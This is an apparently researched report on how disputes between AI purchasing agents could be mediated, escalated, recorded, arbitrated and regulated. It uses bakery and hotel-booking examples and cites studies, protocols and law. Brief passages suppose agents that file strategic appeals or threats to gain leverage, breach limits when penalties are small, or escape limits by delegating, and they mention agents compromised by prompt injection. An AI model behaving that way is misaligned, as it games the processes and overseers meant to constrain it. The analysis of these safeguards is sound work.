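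A mediator's legitimacy comes largely from the parties' consent, so a person who pressures them into a deal is no more legitimate than a program that does. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, warn that AI mediators must not impose solutions and that bias could compromise their neutrality. Human mediators can fail in the same ways, but the parties can question them, complain to their professional body and sometimes sue them.

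This accountability is worth little if the person has no real influence on the result. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the presence of an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight. Companies and policymakers tell users to check what agents do, but the agents' designers rarely give them the means to do it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A mediator who approves an agent-drafted settlement every two minutes would be in that position.

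### Can a person understand the dispute?

No published experiment appears to have tested people mediating between AI agents. Hale and Gratch came close with an experiment in which 164 people each played an online seller accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. The two sides argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were novices recruited online. If no seller turned up in time, the researchers gave a human mediator two AI parties instead. They left those sessions out of their analysis, but some data on people mediating between AI agents may therefore already exist.

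The talks ended in impasse in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Human mediators could plausibly have prevented 15 impasses in every 100 disputes or caused more than 20.

Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator spoke, but didn't fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. The AI mediator suggested a trade between issues at 38% of its opportunities, while the novices did so at 7% of theirs. When the parties' priorities left a lot of room for trades, AI mediation also seemed to produce more joint value, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

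Calming the parties matters less when both are software, although their principals may still be angry. The result on trades is more relevant, because every mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, but the novices rarely used this information. In the bakery's dispute, a novice might know about the Monday deliveries and still propose splitting the cash. Trained mediators might do much better, and Hale and Gratch say AI still needs to be compared with them before anyone uses it in high-stakes disputes. Meanwhile, agents that brief a mediator should list possible trades as well as each side's demands.

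*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses language models as both the parties and the mediators, and gives the parties different styles, such as competing, compromising or avoiding the conflict. Replacing the simulated mediator with a trained person would be an easy first test of human mediation between agents.

### What a mediator learns from the agents

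MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch in which AI can sit in front of, beside, behind or between the parties. A human mediator takes the seat between them. But when agents have sat in front and negotiated for their principals, most of what the mediator knows about the dispute comes from those agents.

Bergen and Kraus studied a related arrangement, in which an AI system prepares people for mediation and writes a report on their interests and emotions for the human mediator who takes over. They had 38 students talk for 8 to 10 minutes with either the system or a professional mediator about a roommate quarrel over chores, noise and guests. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose about equally in both groups.

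However, students who had talked with the AI system rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards (+0.20 on average, on a 5-point scale), while those who had talked with a person rated them as less important (−0.36). The system affirmed what students told it in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate. Revised instructions reduced this to 16.8%. The shift in ratings is weak evidence because there were so few students, but it suggests that an agent could make its principal less willing to compromise and then describe that principal's wishes accurately to a mediator.

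Some attorneys similarly complain that clients who use AI arrive with unrealistic expectations and inaccurate case law, according to Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*. The attorneys aren't neutral, since they also complain that these clients second-guess them more often, but a mediator would face the same expectations.

A more serious danger is that the mediator adopts the briefing agent's opinion without noticing. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advice programme for farmers and then recommended whether to expand or end it.

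Four decisions in the analysis, such as how to measure productivity, each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

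The 86% covers the four analytical decisions. The agent's stance on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions shape the final one. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard than usual.

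Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no view of their own didn't make a mistake by following the agent. However, analysts who had already taken a side were much more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other one, which is harder to explain as indifference. And in a dispute, each defensible reading of a vague clause favours one party. Suppose a platform's briefing agent leans towards suppliers in 1,000 close disputes, and mediators follow it as often as the analysts did. Suppliers would then get the reading that favours them in 860 cases instead of 500, and few of the mediators' written reasons would show the agent's influence.

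Mediators might follow agents less than the analysts did. A mediator usually hears from two agents that want opposite things, while each analyst had only one agent. Hearing from both helps if they notice different facts, but two copies of one model might both describe the bakery's dispute as a quarrel over cash and leave out the Monday deliveries. Lasser (2026) also points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the analysts' task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them.

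An operator could test how much its mediators rely on the briefings they receive. For a set of closed disputes, it could write one briefing that favours the buyer and another that favours the seller, then assign the briefings to mediators at random. If the mediators' proposals favour the same side as their briefings, the operator is paying for human mediators but getting little independent judgement from them.

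Expertise seems to help, though experts may get less done. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals take the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. The sample is small, but an expert who reviews settlements would face the same choice between working carefully and keeping the queue short.

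Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of AI can erode the skills that oversight requires. A platform could counter this by giving mediators only the contract and the original messages in some disputes, so that they keep practising finding the facts themselves.

### In time

According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), agents already transact at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight. No person could approve each deal as it happened. But a dispute can be settled more slowly than the trade that caused it, because waiting doesn't change facts such as whether a delivery was late. If €300 of a bakery's €2,000 bill for late boxes is in dispute, the bakery can pay the other €1,700 while a third party holds the €300 until the dispute is settled.

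A human mediator is too slow when the thing in dispute will soon be gone. Suppose two agents claim the last refrigerated space on a lorry that leaves in ten minutes. Waiting for a mediator would probably leave the space unused and spoil both loads. A rule or a random draw has to allocate the space at once, and a mediator can deal with compensation later. There is time for a mediator in most disputes over money, but in few disputes over who gets something now.

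### At the volume that arises

Suppose agents make one million deals a day and 1% of them lead to a dispute. At 20 minutes each, the 10,000 disputes take 3,333 hours, which is a full day's work for 417 mediators on eight-hour shifts. An office of that size would be large but feasible. At €60 an hour, mediation costs €20 per dispute, or 20 cents per deal if spread across all deals. The cost per dispute is a bigger obstacle than the number of mediators, since few people will want to pay €20 to mediate a dispute over a €20 purchase.

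The figure of 417 is a minimum, because it doesn't allow for breaks or busy days. If mediators spend 80% of their time on cases, 521 are needed. Twenty minutes per dispute is also optimistic for anything beyond a simple refund. At three hours each, the same disputes would need 3,750 mediators. Human mediators already skip some preparation. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations with the parties before the session in civil cases, and 61% did so in family cases.

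Disputes between agents may also arrive in waves, because copies of a model tend to misread the same clause in the same way. If an update raised the dispute rate to 5% for one day, the 521 mediators would need about 15 more days to clear the backlog. But if thousands of disputes were over one clause, mediators might settle most of them by putting one careful interpretation to all the parties.

Sorting the disputes first reduces the number of mediators far more than hurrying them would. The shares in this table are invented.

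| Route | Disputes a day | Staff time | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery records and a fixed rule settle it | 6,000 | None | 0 |
| A principal answers one question | 2,500 | None | 0 |
| The agents settle, and an expert checks one settlement in ten | 1,000 | 15 minutes per check | 3 |
| A mediator works with both principals | 500 | 60 minutes | 63 |

The total is 66 people instead of 417, even though each mediator spends three times as long on a case. If the hard cases took three hours each, the platform would need 188 mediators, still less than half of 417. Large online marketplaces have worked in roughly this way for years. By the early 2010s, eBay reportedly handled about 60 million disputes a year and closed about 90% of them without involving its staff.

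Sorting also creates errors. If the system wrongly closed 2% of the 9,500 disputes that never reach a mediator, 190 principals a day would have a legitimate complaint. The remedy is to let either principal insist on a human mediator. If principals did so in 5% of these disputes, and each appeal took 20 minutes, the platform would need another 20 mediators.

That estimate assumes that people decide whether to appeal. An agent can appeal in a second, and one told to get the best possible result may appeal every time, or threaten to as a bargaining tactic. A small fee that the platform refunds if the appeal succeeds would discourage this. The 1% dispute rate is also an assumption, and it could be higher if mediation is free, because agents would have little reason to settle before asking for it.

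### Rules declared beforehand

Clearer terms can prevent some disputes, so that people don't have to mediate them. In *SARC* (short for state, action space, reward and constraints), Besanson (2026) proposes that people declare an agent's constraints before it starts work, in a form that software can enforce. Each constraint includes its source, its type, the condition the software must test, when to test it and what to do if the test fails.

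The software can use a gate to check an action before the agent takes it, a monitor to track it as it happens, an auditor to check it afterwards, and a router to send some decisions to a person. Hard limits, such as a ban on paying unapproved suppliers, block the action. Soft limits trigger a milder response, such as slowing the agent's spending. The deadline for a person's decision depends on how long the action can still be undone. When one agent delegates a task to another, the limits pass along with the task, so an agent can't escape them by delegating.

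Besanson also points out that penalties generally can't replace hard limits, because an agent will break a limit whenever the penalty is smaller than its gain.

In the bakery's case, the principals could have stated that the boxes must arrive by Tuesday evening and that each working day of delay costs the supplier €100. The agents would then have had nothing to argue about on Wednesday, and the supplier's software could have paid the refund automatically. The rule wouldn't help if the driver claimed to have come on Tuesday and found the bakery closed, because the principals would then disagree about a fact and somebody would have to look at the evidence.

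Besanson tested the design in 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task. The design let through no violations of hard limits when its tests were exact, and it cut overruns of soft limits by 89.5% compared with a system that only enforced machine-readable policies. The design nearly guarantees the first result, since a gate that recognises and blocks every violation lets none through. When Besanson made the tests less reliable, more violations got through as the error rate rose. It is easy to write an exact test for "late" if the contract names an hour, but impossible to write one for "reasonable compensation".

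Besanson's test compared its system only with other ways of enforcing rules. None of them had agents negotiate their conflicts, so the test can't show whether rules or negotiation works better. In the power-network experiment, direct negotiation achieved more in total than a fixed procedure, but its results were much less consistent. Agents that negotiate can also find trades that nobody wrote into the rules, though rules protect a principal whose agent is the weaker bargainer.

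A contract can use both. If the rule gives the bakery €100 for a late delivery, that refund becomes the disagreement point for any further negotiation. The agents might then agree on three guaranteed Monday deliveries instead, which are worth €240 to the bakery and cost the supplier €60, so both principals do better than under the rule. If the agents can't agree, or if the supplier's agent has no permission to promise Mondays and its principal doesn't answer, the refund applies without a mediator.

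### When an agent should escalate

Escalation means that an agent hands a decision to a person instead of settling it itself. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* uses two tests for dividing decisions between people and AI: how ambiguous the decision is and how much is at risk. One can combine them in a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's choice differs from what its principal would want, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the principal's answer would prevent the loss, the agent should ask when

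*pL* > *c*.

Suppose it costs €10 to interrupt the bakery's owner. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner would reject a settlement that is €20 too low. The expected loss is €6, less than the cost of interrupting, so the agent should settle without asking. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that the waiver of all claims will matter, in which case the bakery could lose the full €2,000. That expected loss is €100, so the agent should ask the owner before agreeing to the waiver.

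The formula's weakness is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself. The agents in Project Swap often misjudged their principals' tastes, and an agent may be wrong about its principal more often than it thinks. So a careful operator would also require an agent to stop, whatever its estimate, when a settlement exceeds its authority, can't be undone or would cancel something its principal explicitly asked for.

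Agents already ask for help in other kinds of work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that on complex tasks, the programming agent Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that most of its actions are low-risk and reversible. This is encouraging, but a bakery can't take back a claim it has signed away as easily as a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

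The agent must also choose the right person to ask. If it doesn't know what its principal wants, it should ask the principal, who may be able to answer quickly. If both principals have made their wishes clear and the agents still can't find terms that satisfy both, they need a mediator. If the agents have agreed but can't tell whether the settlement is legally or technically sound, they need an expert. Mediators are the scarcest of these people, so an agent shouldn't send them every problem. It shouldn't send every problem to its principal either, because the principal would end up negotiating the deal they had delegated.

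Sometimes nobody answers, so the contract has to state what happens in the meantime, and that choice affects who answers. If the supplier keeps the disputed €300 until its manager replies, the manager has a reason not to reply. If a third party holds the money and releases it to the bakery after a week without an answer, the manager will probably read the message.

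## Identity, records, liability and arbitration for deals between agents

A contract can specify what happens when nobody responds to a dispute, but someone still has to prove what the agents agreed and identify the company that owes the money. People who make a deal leave emails, drafts and signatures, but two agents may leave partial or contradictory records unless their developers plan for record-keeping.

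*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposal for settling such disputes, gives the example of a small American business that sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The owner meant Portland, Oregon, but the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. Suppose the agent dealt with the hotel's own agent, the price was within budget, and the payment went through. To get any money back, the owner needs to know who is responsible for the hotel's agent, what the business's agent had authority to do, which terms governed the booking, and who has to pay for the mistake.

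### Who stands behind an agent

A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so knowing an agent's name isn't enough to make a claim. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes an agent identifier, which picks out one agent, from identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company. The owner needs identity binding to make a claim, while an engineer investigating why a thousand bookings went wrong needs the identifier.

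Both usually depend on digital signatures. The hotel keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature is genuine and the message hasn't been altered. A certificate from a trusted organisation links the public key to the hotel's legal name.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, gives agents a common way to find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its provider, its skills and how to contact it. The provider writes the card and can sign it, but the signature only proves who made the claims, not that they are true. Payment card networks add an outside check. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents that Visa has approved can identify themselves to merchants, which helps merchants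 tell them from malicious bots.

Even with an outside check, a valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. The key may be stolen, and an agent compromised by prompt injection still signs with the same key. The provider can also replace the model behind an agent without changing its key. Even if the certificate identifies a real company, that company may have no money to pay a claim.

### What the agent had authority to do

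Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records an agent's authority in signed files called mandates. An intent mandate records what the owner wants and sets limits, a cart mandate fixes the exact purchase and price, and a payment mandate shows payment companies that an agent is involved. An owner who is present can approve the cart before paying. Otherwise the agent shops alone under the intent mandate, so that mandate needs to describe accurately what the owner wants.

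In the hotel example, the booking would pass a software check of its price and dates against the mandate. If the mandate had included a field for the state, the software would have rejected the room in Maine before any money moved. Mandates therefore work well against errors the principal anticipated and against overspending by an agent. Mastercard likewise has software enforce the spending limits that organisations set for their agents.

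If the company that runs an agent keeps the only record of the user's mandate, it could write a mandate that suits it after something goes wrong. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), one of several proposals posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, would prevent this by requiring the record to be signed with the user's private key. But the user may still approve a mandate that the agent drafted from a misunderstanding. Stone calls these hallucinated mandates and lists them as an unsolved risk for smaller transactions.

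A principal can also withdraw an agent's authority. Under IETF's *ATXN* (2026), a companion to Stone's proposal, each principal controls an online address that publishes signed notices of these withdrawals, and sellers must check it before they deal. If a seller checks only once an hour, a dismissed agent can keep buying from it for up to an hour.

### Which terms applied

If the hotel offers free cancellation, the owner can cancel the room in Maine without an arbitrator. But the owner has to prove that this was the policy when the agent booked, and the hotel may have changed its website since.

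The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard for this kind of proof. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of arbitration, launched it in June 2026 with the software company Integra Ledger and contributors including Google and IBM. The protocol uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a document. Changing one word changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same fingerprint.

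According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the buyer's agent fetches the terms before it commits and checks them against the fingerprint the seller quoted. The fingerprint goes on record with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recalculate the fingerprint from its copy and show that it matches the one on record. The payment record doesn't have to contain the terms, so they can stay private.

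A seller can adopt the protocol in four levels, which Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* relates to legal doctrines.

| Level | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terms at a public address | Whether the seller changed them later |
| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms, tied to the transaction | Whether the buyer agreed to them |
| 3 | The buyer's signature on the fingerprint | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
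| 4 | A forum for disputes, a jurisdiction and contacts for returns | Whether a court will enforce the clause |

The association says the protocol proves an agreement but doesn't make it enforceable. It also doesn't make the terms fair. In Legal Context Protocol's sample transaction, the seller chooses the arbitration rules and the place, and the buyer's policy requires only that some route to a remedy exists. A buyer's agent that checks for a dispute clause without evaluating its terms could commit a business in Oregon to arbitrate in New York over a $250 room. The sample names the AAA's own rules, so the association stands to gain if many sellers copy it.

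### What happened

Transaction logs use the same fingerprints, or hashes. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. This protects against small edits, but a company that holds the only copy can rewrite the chain from the altered entry onwards. To prevent that, an outsider, such as the other party or a timestamping service, has to hold a recent hash.

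A log also can't show what nobody recorded, and storing a false entry securely doesn't make it true. Stone adds that even a perfect log may prove that the agent searched for hotels, chose one and paid, but not that its principal asked for this. Many designs for agent commerce have missed this point.

### Does the deal bind the principal?

American law mostly treats software agents as tools. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. A business can't escape a contract merely by pointing out that software made it.

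*Appendix E* reports no binding court ruling on whether an agent that buys from a site has accepted terms the site merely posts. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* suggests asking which terms governed, which act counted as acceptance, and whether the agent stayed within the authority its principal had delegated. A principal may also be bound by what it does later. If a business owner notices that the agent booked Maine by mistake but sends an employee there anyway, a court would probably find that the business had ratified the booking.

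The AAA warned that the doctrines of consent and ratification fit autonomous agents badly, according to Vaughn in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*. A few months later, when it launched the protocol, it emphasised that contract law has long accommodated automated deals. Both can be true, because the statutes establish that agents can form a contract but leave the agent's authority and much of the contract's content to older law.

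Courts have a little experience with mistakes in trades between programs. In 2017 a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the Quoine exchange, and Quoine cancelled the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) that Quoine had broken its contract. The court decided whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake by asking what the seller's programmer had known when writing the program. This test worked because the program always responded to the same input in the same way. It would work less well for the hotel, because nobody decided in advance how a language model would answer a request for a room in Portland.

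The United Nations' trade law commission proposed a more suitable test in its 2024 model law on automated contracting, though the test is optional for countries that adopt the law. If a program does something its owner couldn't reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it. The case could then depend on the messages between the agents. If the business's agent had mentioned a client meeting in Oregon, the hotel should perhaps have noticed the mistake.

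The table applies these ideas to the booking. Actual results would depend on the contract and the state.

| What the records show | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The mandate left out the state | The business |
| The mandate named Oregon, but the hotel couldn't have known | The business, which may have a claim against its agent's provider |
| The business's agent told the hotel's agent that the trip was to Oregon | Perhaps the hotel |
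| The hotel's agent described the hotel as being in Oregon | The hotel |

A 2024 Canadian ruling is a precedent for the last row. The tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim against the provider in the second row may be worth little, because software companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service.

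### What the card networks have decided

For card purchases, the card networks' private rules may matter sooner than any court. In July 2026, Visa announced that agents were making live purchases from European merchants on behalf of cardholders (Visa, 2026). Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa had released a framework for such payments on 18 April.

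Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, an article by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. The cardholder must also define the payment instructions, and the order confirmation must be kept for 120 days. The confirmation shows what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the request. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has published a dispute code for agents' mistakes.

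Chargebacks, in which a bank takes a payment back from a merchant, fit the hotel example poorly. The Green Sheet, a payments magazine, sorts traditional card disputes into criminal fraud, merchant error and buyer's remorse. Here nobody committed fraud, and the hotel supplied the room the agent ordered. The agent's owner regrets the purchase but never chose it. Under Visa's rule as quoted, the business would probably pay.

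American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Whether that includes a purchase by an agent that reasonably followed a vague instruction depends on what counts as erroneous.

Whoever pays for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an agent has the wrong Portland in mind. The expected loss is $5, and asking the owner would take a few seconds. A provider that had to cover the loss would make its agent ask. If the owner pays, the provider may leave the question out, because customers like agents that don't interrupt them. But if the provider covered the full loss, owners would have less reason to write careful mandates. Splitting the loss would give both a reason to take care, but the lawyers and payment specialists at Clifford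 Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) considered the division of responsibility between, for example, wallets and mandates unresolved.

### Disputes a program can decide

Stone's Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP) starts from the premise that a principal can be dissatisfied even when the log is perfect. A program decides disputes that can be resolved by computation from the records, including whether someone tampered with the log, whether the agent exceeded a machine-readable limit, and whether the agent's authority had expired. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, whether an instruction was ambiguous, and whether something that met the specification was still unfit for its purpose.

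Careful drafting can move a dispute from one route to the other. A program could have decided the hotel dispute if the mandate had contained a check on the state.

Under ADRP, the hotel dispute goes as follows:

1. The business's agent notices the problem and flags it. Only principals can file a dispute, so the owner has 72 hours to act on the flag.
2. The owner files and pays a fee of $25, which is 10% of the price. The $250 stays frozen.
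3. A verifiable lottery selects AI arbitrators from a list that the business accepted when it deployed the agent. Disputes over more than $1,000 go to human arbitrators.
4. The panel finds that the mandate was ambiguous and contained no automatic checks. It awards $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel.
5. The business gets half of its fee back, so the mistake costs it $87.50 in total.

Anyone with the records can rerun the program to check that the payment follows from the ruling, but this doesn't show that the ruling was right, and this one is hard to justify. The hotel supplied the room that the agent booked, yet it gives up $175 and may not be able to sell the room to anyone else. The provider of the business's agent pays nothing because it isn't a party. One could defend the split because it would lead hotels to ask which Portland a guest means, but the business and its agent could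 have checked just as easily.

The time limit is also a problem, because the seller gets the money if nobody objects within 72 hours of delivery. If the booking confirmation counts as delivery, an owner who discovers the mistake at the airport a month later is too late to object.

The filing fee discourages only very weak claims. If an owner gets back $250 plus the $25 fee after winning, and loses only the fee otherwise, filing is profitable on average whenever the chance of winning is above one in eleven. To stop harassment, Stone also suggests capping each principal's disputes at 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Read literally, this cap would stop a business with fewer than 200 transactions a month from ever filing a dispute, and would probably exclude the small business in Stone's own example.

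It is unclear how many disputes a program could decide. Stone reports that existing platforms settle between 60% and 95% of disputes automatically, and that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, depend on ambiguous specifications. But cases that reach arbitration are probably harder than average, so ambiguous specifications may be less common among disputes overall. ADRP came out of a brainstorming session among nine AI agents. One estimated a 25% chance that a typical mandate would contain enough automatic checks, and another estimated 35–45%. These are guesses, and Stone sensibly asks for a 90-day trial before anyone relies on the system.

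The earlier *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, or ADP (Kotecha, 2025), specifies how agents file claims, answer them and submit evidence, and it links every step in a log like the ones described above. The parties choose mediation, arbitration, an expert's decision or a mixture. The person or AI system deciding the case issues the result in one version for software and one for people. ADP suits disputes such as its own example, in which a customer claims $5,000 because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. Unlike ADRP, it lets agents file disputes themselves, which is faster but makes it easier to flood the other side with claims.

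ADP and ADRP are individual proposals, not adopted standards. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. ADP was due to expire on 17 April 2026. The task force's page for Stone's draft, last updated in September 2026, lists no working group or other official stream for it. Both authors have commercial interests. Kotecha's company runs the first ADP service, and Stone's company would choose the arbitrators for ADRP.

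### Arbitrators with and without software

An arbitrator's decision is useful only if the loser has to obey it. American courts generally enforce arbitration agreements and awards, and under the New York Convention awards are often easier to enforce abroad than court judgments. But a court first has to accept that the parties agreed to arbitrate. Stone acknowledges that following ADRP doesn't guarantee that it will, so the court may still have to decide whether the agent had authority to agree on a party's behalf.

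Existing institutions are preparing for such cases. In July 2026, the American Arbitration Association announced a panel of arbitrators for disputes over blockchains, agentic commerce and autonomous transactions (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract, and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). The members include lawyers, a law professor and a Google Cloud executive. They can read a contract and a transaction log, but paying one to decide a dispute over a $250 room would make little sense.

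Software could lower that cost. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system the association runs, in which an AI summarises each side's claims and evidence and the parties check the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the case, changes the draft where necessary and issues the final award. The system takes only commercial and construction cases with two parties and no hearing, and both parties must opt in.

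The association advertises savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, so these figures probably rest on few finished cases. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Professional analysts often adopted an agent's view without noticing, and an arbitrator might do the same. Showing the parties the draft would let them challenge its reasoning before the arbitrator signs, but it would add time and invite another round of argument.

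States may limit the use of AI in arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) covers a California bill that would stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The AAA's system could probably comply because a person decides each case, but ADRP's panels of AI arbitrators probably couldn't. This matters most for small disputes, where human arbitrators cost too much.

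### What governments ask of multi-agent systems

Public frameworks cover the control of agents in more detail than who is liable when two agents make a bad deal. Singapore published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May. It recommends that organisations limit the tools and data each agent can use, give each agent an identity linked to someone accountable, decide when a person has to approve an action, and test agents together as well as separately. These measures would help a company manage its own agents more than they would help it deal with an outside agent, which it can neither test nor limit.

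The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. In a concept paper that month, it asked how organisations could adapt existing identity and access standards to agents, and how they could trace an agent's action to the person who authorised it. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, but companies often write them into contracts, and courts can use them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

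EU law is binding but wasn't written for deals between agents. The AI Act's strictest duties, including logging and human oversight, apply to uses it lists as high-risk, which don't include ordinary purchasing. The act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't help when both sides are software. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on product liability treat software as a product. Only individuals can claim compensation under these rules, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a business that pays for the wrong hotel room gets nothing. EU consumer law can override unfair terms that a consumer's agent has accepted.

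British regulators have so far mostly relied on existing law. The competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that consumer law applies to transactions by agents (The Payments Association, *Agentic commerce in UK retail*). The Treasury is considering whether agents' payments need new rules (*Payments Forward Plan*). Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has argued that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, which makes it more important to know afterwards whose agent did what (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

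### Should agents have to register?

Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, lists several options for governing agents, including mandatory registration of the wallets they control, caps on what those wallets can spend, and powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. A later post on the blog, *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), asks whether a central body should mandate agent identity, much as regulators require banks to verify their customers.

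With a register, victims could find the responsible company, and sellers could check in one place whether an agent's authority was still valid. A register could also reveal that twenty apparently independent agents belong to one firm, which matters in auctions and for competition authorities. It would not have prevented the loss in the hotel case, because the parties there were easy to find and the loss came from a vague instruction that didn't specify which Portland the owner meant.

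A register would also collect sensitive information. If an agent used one identifier everywhere, sellers could combine their records and work out what its principal buys, from medicines to legal advice. The Clifford Chance roundtable saw a deeper clash between the internet's privacy norms and banks' identification requirements. One compromise is for the registrar to know the principal's name while the agent shows each seller a different pseudonym. In a dispute, an arbitrator or court could then order the registrar to reveal the name. The principal would still have to trust the registrar not to leak or misuse its list.

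Fixed registration costs would fall hardest on small firms. If registration cost $500 a year, a business whose agent makes 20 purchases a year would pay $25 per purchase, while a company that makes 100,000 would pay half a cent. Registering every agent separately would be even worse, because an orchestrator may start dozens of subagents for one task and delete them an hour later. It would make more sense to register the principal once and let it sign for its agents.

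Private registers can exclude people as well. American Express covers only registered agents, and merchants may turn away agents that a card network hasn't approved. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, points out that a legally valid transaction can still be commercially blocked. A small firm that runs its own agent on a free model might obey every law and still find that few shops will sell to it. A public register with low fees and a right of appeal could be fairer than leaving the decision to each network.

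Many small purchases don't need a register. If a third party holds a hotel guest's $250 until check-in, the hotel can get paid without knowing whom the booking agent represents, and the guest can recover the money if there is no room. Holding the payment isn't enough when a deal can cause more damage than the price covers, as when a $20 machine part ruins a production line, or when the agent buys on credit. Regulators could require verified principals for those deals but not for other cheap, prepaid ones.
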